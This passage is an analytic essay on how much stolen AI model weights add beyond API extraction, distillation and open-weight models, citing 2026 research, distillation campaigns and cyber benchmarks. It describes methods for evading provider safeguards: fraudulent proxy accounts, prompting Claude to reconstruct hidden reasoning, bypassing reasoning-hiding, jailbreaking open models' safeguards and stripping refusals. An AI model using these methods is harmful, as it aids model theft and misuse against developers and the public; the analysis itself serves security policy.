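The attacks that researchers have found since then recover less or need more favourable conditions. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API that reveals only its response time and the probability of each token it returns. They used these to estimate a model's width, depth and total size, all of which a weight file gives exactly. On 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average. For models with more than three billion weights, their estimates of depth and total size were off by as much as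 53 per cent on average. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

Li estimates size more cheaply by asking a model 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, on the theory that storing more facts takes more weights. The estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about three in either direction, so a model estimated at a trillion weights might have anywhere from 300 billion to three trillion. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues use only 20 probabilities from a single request, but they learn only the number format in which the model computes its scores.

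Some APIs may still reveal more. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, exploited tiny rounding effects in systems that let customers bias tokens but hide the probabilities. By observing only which tokens came out, they recovered the output layer of one small model, again up to an unknown transformation. Even when partial extraction succeeds, it reaches only the output layer.

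### Looking inside

Someone with the weights can stop the model partway through a calculation, read the activations, change them and see how the answer changes. Interpretability researchers do this to try to explain how a model arrives at its behaviour.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) compares what can be learned from a model's activations, the numbers computed inside it, with what can be learned from its final scores. The study trained probes, much like the one in Fable 5's cyber filter, to work out attributes of the model's input. Probes did better with activations from the most informative layer than with only the two highest final scores, and the activations held information even about background details. But the gap narrowed when the probes could see more of the final scores, and 20 were enough to recover many attributes reliably. The study says many frontier APIs, including Google's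 Gemini and several OpenAI models, return that many, but Ellis and colleagues say most providers now return just one. If the study is right about current APIs, customers can see some of what white-box researchers see, though they still can't change anything inside the model.

Activations can also expose other people's data. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recovered the exact input text from the last layer's activations in 73 per cent of cases, and in 96 per cent with a more accurate setting. The method requires white-box access, so stolen weights could help a thief who had also obtained activations from the hosted service to read what customers had typed.

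Weaknesses that a thief finds in a stolen copy may also affect the hosted model. Zhou and colleagues report attacks developed on open models that also worked on closed ones.

Access to a model's weights would probably add only modestly to general research on how language models work, because researchers can already study open-weight models freely. The gain is larger for questions about one particular model, or about abilities that no open model has yet. A rival who wanted to know why Fable 5 was so good at writing exploits would need its weights. It is much less certain that the rival could use the explanation to build a better model of its own.

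### Building on a stolen model

A more direct use of stolen weights is to train them further. Training a model to predict text produces only a base model, which developers then teach to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. This second stage is called post-training. A thief who steals the finished weights gets a model that already does all this well. An intelligence agency could then train it on intercepted documents, for example, or a rival company could try to make it better at programming and sell the result.

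The fine-tuning that developers sell through their APIs is a limited version of this. The customer never receives the weights, and the provider sees the customer's examples and decides which models to offer and what kinds of training to allow. A law firm that wants contracts in its house style may accept these limits. But API fine-tuning is a poor substitute for the weights for an intelligence agency that doesn't want to show its documents to a foreign company, or for a rival developer that wants to train the model for months, alter its architecture, and build its next model on the result.

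Developers' releases suggest that an old model can be very valuable as a base for new ones. According to Li, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, appears to have made its V3.1 and V3.2 models by training V3 further. A thief with comparable skill and computing power could do the same with a stolen model.

But the thief would face some handicaps. Companies often store the models that serve customers in a compressed form, with each weight rounded to 4 or 8 bits, as Carlini and colleagues note. Rounded weights are probably a worse starting point for serious training. The thief also gets the finished model, which may be harder to adapt to new purposes than the base model the developer's own engineers would start from. Successive rounds of fine-tuning can also make a model retain facts less well, according to evidence cited by Li.

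The largest handicap for someone who steals the weights is not having the developer's training recipe. A capable rival developer has recipes of its own, so it could do much more with the weights than a criminal group could. How much it would gain over training an open-weight model in the same way depends on how much better the stolen model is as a starting point.

### Old weights and new models

If developers build new models on old bases, a thief can also learn from stolen weights about models that don't exist yet. Anyone who had stolen Opus 4 before Anthropic released Opus 4.1 would have had a close relative of the new model, very likely with the same architecture and most of the same knowledge. The thief would have lacked the additional post-training.

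Developers seldom say which of their models share a base, so outsiders have to infer it. Li does this from wrong answers. Two models that trained separately may both fail to know when an obscure museum opened, but they will rarely invent the same wrong year. For each pair of models, Li puts 400 questions about rare facts and calculates:

similarity = questions with the same wrong answer ÷ questions that both models got wrong

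Refusals don't count as wrong answers. Pairs from different companies typically score 0. Li reads a score of 0.30 or more as a shared base and 0.10 to 0.30 as further training from a common ancestor. A score below 0.10 suggests that the developer retrained the model. The table gives some of the results, with the number of matching answers calculated from Li's ratios.

| Models compared | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Similarity | Li's reading |
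|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | Clearly related |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 3 | 0.09 | Retrained |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15 | 0 | 0.00 | Retrained |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 15 | 2 | 0.13 | On the boundary |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5 | 48 | 1 | 0.02 | Retrained |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro | 69 | 7 | 0.10 | Related, probably through a shared base |

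Taken at face value, this suggests that leading American developers often retrain between versions, even when the version number hardly changes. Old weights would then become a poor guide to new models fairly quickly. But the counts are so small that one fewer matching answer would have moved Sonnet 4.6 into the "retrained" group, and Li calls the individual results "suggestive, not conclusive". The test can also show resemblance between models that nobody would expect to share a base. GPT-5 and Grok 4, from rivals OpenAI and xAI, score 0.38 on 21 questions.

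The results for OpenAI are the most puzzling. Li finds similarity below 0.10 at every step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, as if OpenAI had retrained the model each time. Yet The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, implies that none of those models had a fully new base. They could both be right if OpenAI trained an old base so heavily that its characteristic mistakes disappeared, since Li acknowledges that the test can't tell a model trained from scratch from one whose base the developer has changed substantially. In that case, someone who stole GPT-5 would have held a distant ancestor of the next several models.

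Even less evidence is available for the newest models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in both pre-training and later stages of training, which suggests but does not establish that the model has a new base.

Outsiders can't tell how much a stolen released model would reveal about its successor, but the developer can, because it knows which of its models share a base. If the next model is a further-trained version of one already released, a thief who takes the older weights has part of the new model, so the developer can't fully protect the new model without also securing the old one.

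## How much of a released model can be copied through its API?

Premise 2 is that distillation copies much of what an API customer cannot buy outright. In distillation, a rival trains a new model, called the student, on the answers of the original model, called the teacher. This does not recover any of the teacher's weights, and the student behaves like the teacher only in some respects. The premise holds to the extent that the student acquires the teacher's abilities, and people who have studied the evidence disagree about how far it does.

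### From prompts to a student

Suppose a developer has a model that is weak at repairing software and wants it to learn from Claude.

The developer first chooses prompts. Random questions would waste money, so it prepares thousands of tasks around the one skill it wants to copy, such as bug reports with the faulty code attached. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a slightly altered version of a typical prompt from a real campaign. In it, the sender tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for "complete and transparent reasoning". Such a prompt looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

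Next the developer collects the answers, which takes some effort if Anthropic refuses to serve that developer. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies use commercial proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to disguise them. When Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it.

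The developer then filters what it has collected. It can run the repaired code and throw away answers that fail, remove duplicates, and delete passages where Claude gives its name.

Finally, it trains the student on what is left. Given a prompt and the start of Claude's answer, the student predicts the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the token Claude produced more probable.

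The stronger model can also serve as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. Scoring hard tasks requires a very capable model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of judging whether a model has converted an entire codebase to another programming language without breaking any features. A developer can send its student's attempts to the stronger model and train on the scores that come back, so the student can learn from the stronger model without copying any of its text. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria.

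### What the text leaves out

In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, not just its text. Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can use this method. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's post, that API customers cannot use it because APIs don't expose the information it requires.

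The usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln[p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum is over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Take a vocabulary of only three words and a sentence that begins "The patient has a".

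| Next word | Teacher, p | Student, q | p · ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| cough | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| rash | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0851 |

The divergence is about 0.085 nats. The student's probability for "fever" is 0.2 lower than the teacher's, and its probabilities for "cough" and "rash" are each 0.1 higher. A training step on this loss raises the student's score for "fever" and lowers its scores for the other two words, each in proportion to the size of the error.

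An API customer who receives only text sees just the one word that the teacher drew. The word is "fever" seven times in ten, and training on it moves the student in the right direction, though too far. It is "cough" two times in ten, and training on that lowers the score for "fever", which was already too low. Over many draws, these steps average out to the correction that the full probabilities give at once, so text carries the same information but with much more noise. A distiller usually gets one draw at that point in the sentence, but would need about 84 to estimate the teacher's 0.7 with a typical error of 0.05.

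Customers of the APIs that also return a few token probabilities are somewhere in between.

This arithmetic doesn't measure how much worse a student model performs when it learns from text instead of probabilities. Noise averages out over billions of tokens, and Lambert calls synthetic data (text that a model generates for training) arguably the most useful everyday method for improving models. A distiller can probably compensate for the missing probabilities by collecting more answers.

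The teacher's hidden reasoning is harder to replace. Recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a student trained on it can learn how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Many American developers therefore hide this reasoning from customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude a finished response and asking it to imagine the step-by-step reasoning behind that response. The result may be a good explanation, but it isn't necessarily the reasoning that produced the response.

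Later campaigns seem to have got further. Inc. Russia, covering Anthropic's findings from the summer of 2026, reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek bypassed the mechanism that hides Claude's raw reasoning, extracted that reasoning and trained their own models on it. Anthropic now shows only a summary of the reasoning by default, and in Fable 5.1 it also stopped new API accounts from altering the context before the reasoning. Someone who stole the weights would see all of the reasoning without having to defeat these measures.

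### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The token counts below use Lambert's assumption that an exchange is between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens long.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Abilities it targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
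| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding, tool use |

Lambert estimates the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of it MiniMax's. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, and thinks it was probably the work of a small team that most of the company knew nothing about.

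Anthropic was still watching MiniMax, which had not yet released the model it was training, when a new Claude model came out. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new Claude model.

OpenAI made a similar complaint in February, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to circumvent its access restrictions and harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The White House issued a memorandum on 23 April about what it called industrial-scale campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warning that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved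 a bill to identify and punish the companies involved.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation against Chinese developers on 8 September, in the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It covers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

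The agencies name the models that each company copied, but some of the details are puzzling. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out early that year. Perhaps they mean later versions of R1 and V3, or were imprecise about the dates. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. These problems don't disprove the general charge, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

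Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their models' work, according to Anthropic's summer findings, reported by Inc. Russia. Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million such requests from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times as many exchanges as it had attributed to the company in February. It linked more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. The companies kept some of these conversations for training, though a customer's request is presumably less useful for that than a carefully designed prompt. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Semafor).

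All these allegations come from American developers and the US government, which both have interests at stake. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. The developers also hold most of the evidence, such as the account metadata that Anthropic says it traced to specific DeepSeek researchers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the advisory, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to the AFP report *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, published by The Straits Times.

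China's Commerce Ministry has answered instead, saying that the charges lack evidence and that distillation is a neutral technique used across the industry. It also accused Washington of a double standard because American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. In July, the ministry had similarly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

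The ministry is right that distillation is common. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But how common distillation is doesn't address the complaint about tens of thousands of false accounts.

Some evidence comes from outside the developers and the government. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, analysed Kimi K3's answers after Moonshot released the model on 16 July and found that it identified itself as Claude in a notable share of them. One would expect this if Moonshot had distilled Claude and filtered the data carelessly, but it might also happen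 if K3's training data included some of the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

The timing also limits what Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot used significant Fable 5 data to train K3, but Anthropic only started selling Fable 5 in June, some weeks before K3 came out. The data could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but it can hardly account for the base model.

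### How much a student gains

CNAS infers that distillation has a large benefit, mainly because capable companies in a very competitive market are investing heavily in it, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the benefit were small. It adds that some Chinese researchers have implied that their industry depends on distillation, and that China has relatively few firms supplying the expert data and training environments that American developers buy. It also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI, a research institute, in which distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on specific benchmarks.

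The companies' investment in distillation is weaker evidence of its value than CNAS suggests. API access costs little compared with a frontier training run, so distillation could be worth paying for even if it improved a model only slightly. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development has the same weakness. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is evidence of how much the companies want the data, and only indirectly of how much it helps.

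CNAS also claims that the extracted tokens, even if divided among the three companies, would exceed the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI put that set at 6.4 billion tokens. Dividing Lambert's estimate equally gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many. The split was also far from equal. On Lambert's assumption, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would contain fewer tokens than R1's fine-tuning set.

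CNAS acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect of distillation directly. An experimenter would have to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, but that could be because programming skill is easier to distil or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into what customers will pay for.

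Lambert accepts that distillation can produce massive gains in particular skills, especially for a developer that hasn't built its own training pipeline for them. He still doubts that it is a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, partly because it is difficult to do well. Researchers have seen many cases where training on a certain teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse.

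His other reason is that developers now need large-scale reinforcement learning to train the best models. This training makes a model's successful attempts more likely and its failed ones less likely, so the student has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing in this kind of training, and the student's developer has to pay for it.

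CNAS and Lambert are partly discussing different stages of training. A teacher model can supply tasks for reinforcement learning and grade the results, and fine-tuning on its answers can give the student model a better start. CNAS says a student with a better start solves more of the problems it attempts during reinforcement learning, and so learns from harder ones. Distillation may therefore make reinforcement learning more productive without removing its expense. Someone who stole the finished weights would have a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

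Sokhansanj offers a different reason for doubt, which is that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models even though it had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies in Anthropic's February figures. The point was fair when he made it in July, but it is weaker now that Anthropic has reported 12.1 million forwarded requests from DeepSeek in two weeks. Even in July, the argument was limited because Anthropic counts only what it detects on its own service.

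A distilled model can get ahead of its teacher. At one time Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert credits much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Lambert thinks it unlikely that Chinese models will overtake American ones through distillation, but he doesn't rule it out.

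On balance, distillation probably speeds up a competent developer noticeably, most of all in post-training, and nobody has a trustworthy figure in months.

### Why copying is different from theft

In an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI, Sokhansanj argues that distillation isn't theft of a model, though politicians and developers often describe it that way. If they were right, a company that could distil a model would already have most of what someone who stole the weights would get. But a distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems or download weights or code, and can't see the model's internal workings. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Sokhansanj thinks the clearest offences are the false identities and other tricks that distillers use to get access, which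 American computer-crime law may cover.

He accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning or token-level probabilities, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic's September claim about hidden reasoning, if correct, is the kind of evidence he meant. Stolen weights expose both completely, so the legal line he draws is close to the technical line between copying a model through its API and stealing its weights.

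In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 led many people to ask why anyone should protect weights if a rival could simply distil the model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people sometimes overstate what distillation achieves. Even if DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1 model to make R1, which he had not seen anyone conclusively demonstrate, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He also expected that in some cases distillation would not be enough and an attacker would still want the actual weights, for example where it matters a lot which base model the attacker has.

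Brundage's first point is weaker now, since the campaigns of 2026 are far larger than anything known when he wrote. His second point remains more convincing. Training on a teacher's answers can improve what a student does with its own base model, but it doesn't give the student the teacher's base model. His reply refutes the view that distillation makes weight security pointless, but it leaves open which models need that security most, since he doesn't claim that every set of weights deserves strong protection.

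### What copies well and what does not

The abilities that copy best are those where a good answer shows the student model what to do and the developer can easily check the result. Programming, mathematics and the use of software tools all fit this description, and the accused companies mostly targeted them. The NSA, CISA and FBI list the targets as software engineering, mathematics, legal work, customer-service dialogue and agentic functions, meaning work that a model does over many steps with little supervision. Premise 2 is at least half right for these abilities.

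Broad knowledge is harder to copy. A student model can learn only the facts that appear in the answers its developer has paid for, and a small student has less room to store them. Abilities that the API blocks can hardly be copied at all. A distiller who asks Fable 5 for exploits mostly gets either no answer or one written by Opus 4.8. Distilling ordinary programming probably still makes a student somewhat better at hacking, because the two skills overlap. But it doesn't give the student the abilities Mythos 5 has with the filters off, which someone who stole the weights it shares with Fable 5 would have immediately.

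A distiller also has to rely on answers that the developer can tamper with, whereas a thief can trust a stolen copy as much as the developer trusts its own. The agencies advise developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes further options, such as limiting reasoning depth or switching suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies say distillers already run quality checks to catch such tricks.

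API access has two advantages over stolen weights. First, the teacher model runs on American chips, so distillation saves a Chinese company some of its own scarce chips. Lambert describes it as a shortcut to more computing power for anyone who can't buy enough. Second, a distiller can switch to each new model as it comes out, as MiniMax did, whereas stolen weights go out of date. A company that mainly wants to keep up with the frontier in programming might reasonably prefer a steady supply of good answers over one old set of weights.

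A company with both API access and a stolen model could keep buying answers from the newest model and use the stolen one as a second teacher, whose full probabilities and reasoning it could see without facing filters or bans. This is the use of a stolen model that worries Covino and Delaney. Distillation through the API reduces what such a company gains from theft, but its skill at distillation also lets it get more out of whatever it steals.

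Premise 2 applies much less to a criminal group or an intelligence agency that wants to use a model rather than build one. To distil the model, the group or agency would need a student model, a training operation and months of undetected access, and its copy would still lack the abilities that the filters block.

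## How much do open-weight rivals reduce the gain from theft?

A criminal group that can't distil a frontier model can still download an open-weight one for free. Premise 3 is that open-weight models match a released model within months. If so, anyone who can wait a little, or make do with a slightly weaker model, has much less reason to break into a developer's network. The premise is roughly right about the timing, but a model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable.

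### Why a free download is the right comparison

A downloaded open-weight model is a good substitute for stolen weights if a thief wants to work unobserved, but API access is a poor one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that people can host an open-weight model privately, send no data back to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for the computing. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, downloaded the Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the developer, Z.ai, could not see or block its requests.

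Open-weight models often have weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit, it never refused. Someone who hosts the model can also remove its refusals, just as a thief can with stolen weights.

A stolen model and a downloaded open-weight model offer the same privacy and the same freedom to fine-tune, but a theft can fail or get the thief caught. Someone who wants unmonitored use therefore gains from theft only if the stolen model is more capable by enough to outweigh the cost and risk of stealing it.

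The comparison doesn't suit every thief, since a rival that wants to study Claude in particular gains little by downloading Kimi.

### How analysts measure the lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI published a general estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best models, using an index (the ECI) that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

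"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

The choice of rule matters for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scores 153.5, so on the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, so on the looser rule it could count as level with models released after Gemini 3 Pro.

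Epoch also puts the average gap at 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies a rule close to Epoch's stricter one to a different index. Kimi K3.1 Pro became the leading open-weight model on 4 November, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The lag is smallest on the day a leading open model is released and grows daily until a better one comes out. Launch-day figures therefore understate the lag for a thief, who has to compare the models available when the need arises.

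People also quote an average lag of roughly seven months for Chinese models, and Covino and Delaney give seven to ten months. Both figures compare countries rather than open-weight and closed models. The Chinese side can include models that outsiders can't download, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which Epoch lists as available only by API. It also leaves out American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which by Raschka's measure was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024.

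Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier and Chinese models' lag behind American ones are similar when the best Chinese model is also the best open-weight one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. The open-weight lag is more relevant to a criminal group, which can use an open-weight model from any country instead of stealing one. The lag between countries is more relevant to a Chinese developer, which can also use its own unpublished models.

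### The lag in hacking ability

AISI measured the cyber lag separately by testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

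AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them. It also warns that the result applies only to hacking, and that it can't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

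Later evidence suggests that the lag has not shrunk further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch published this finding in October, according to the list in its *Open-weight models*. This result and the earlier one come from different methods, so they don't establish a trend.

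### What a few months mean in ability

In July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside the strongest American models. They ran the American models without external filters, as a thief would. The table combines results from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with The Decoder's report of the American models' average on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine.

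| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, flaws where the model could run code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average steps completed | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

K3 was the best open-weight model in these tests, well ahead of GLM-5.2, and Raschka estimates that its general capabilities lagged by only 95 days at launch. But K3 never achieved the result attackers most want from an exploit, while the American models achieved it for about half the flaws. The institutes call their results preliminary, and K3's cyber score comes from one benchmark.

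The network attack leaves more room for an attacker with patience. If K3 succeeds one time in ten and its attempts are independent, nine attempts give a success rate of

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61,

which is about what one of the best American models managed in a single attempt. Repetition can be cheap. At the prices AISI used, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network the first few failures might end the operation. K3's rate also comes from a single success, so it could easily be much higher or lower.

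Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a similar view from separate tests of a self-hosted copy. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks, only a few months after closed models first did so. It solved nothing in the hardest suite, which involves open-ended research on real targets. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is less about hacking knowledge than about staying reliable and efficient over a long operation.

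The exploit gap narrowed quickly, though. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in contrasting that model's safeguards with its own, but Epoch's testing supports the claim about ability. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that the model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix shows where the flaw is.

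It is fair to say that open-weight models catch up in hacking ability within months, so the gain from a theft depends heavily on when it happens. For about five months, someone who had stolen Mythos Preview's weights in April could have built exploits that no open-weight model could build. By October, much of that advantage had gone.

### Where the average misleads

Open-weight models can lag closed models by only a short time on average and still be far behind in the few abilities that matter to a thief. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap varies. GPT-5.5 was generally available when CAISI tested it, while Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners.

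| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition maths) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (exploits) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
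| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The open and closed models score nearly the same on the first two tests, but most of the scores are above 90 per cent, so those tests could hardly show a difference. The closed models are far ahead on hacking, which supports the worry about dangerous abilities. But they are equally far ahead on PortBench, which tests a harmless skill, translating a command-line tool into another language. The open models may be weaker at long, difficult technical work generally, which would fit Irregular's explanation. Defenders would still have reason to worry, since serious attacks require that kind of work.

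The gap in the evidence is bigger for biology. Given AISI's warning, the cyber figure can't be applied here, and CAISI's biology benchmark measures how readily and fully a model answers sensitive questions, not whether its answers are correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, but if it also knows less, its willingness to answer may not much help someone trying to make a weapon. Premise 3 is essentially untested for biological harm.

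Open-weight developers may also tune their models for well-known benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI has not published.

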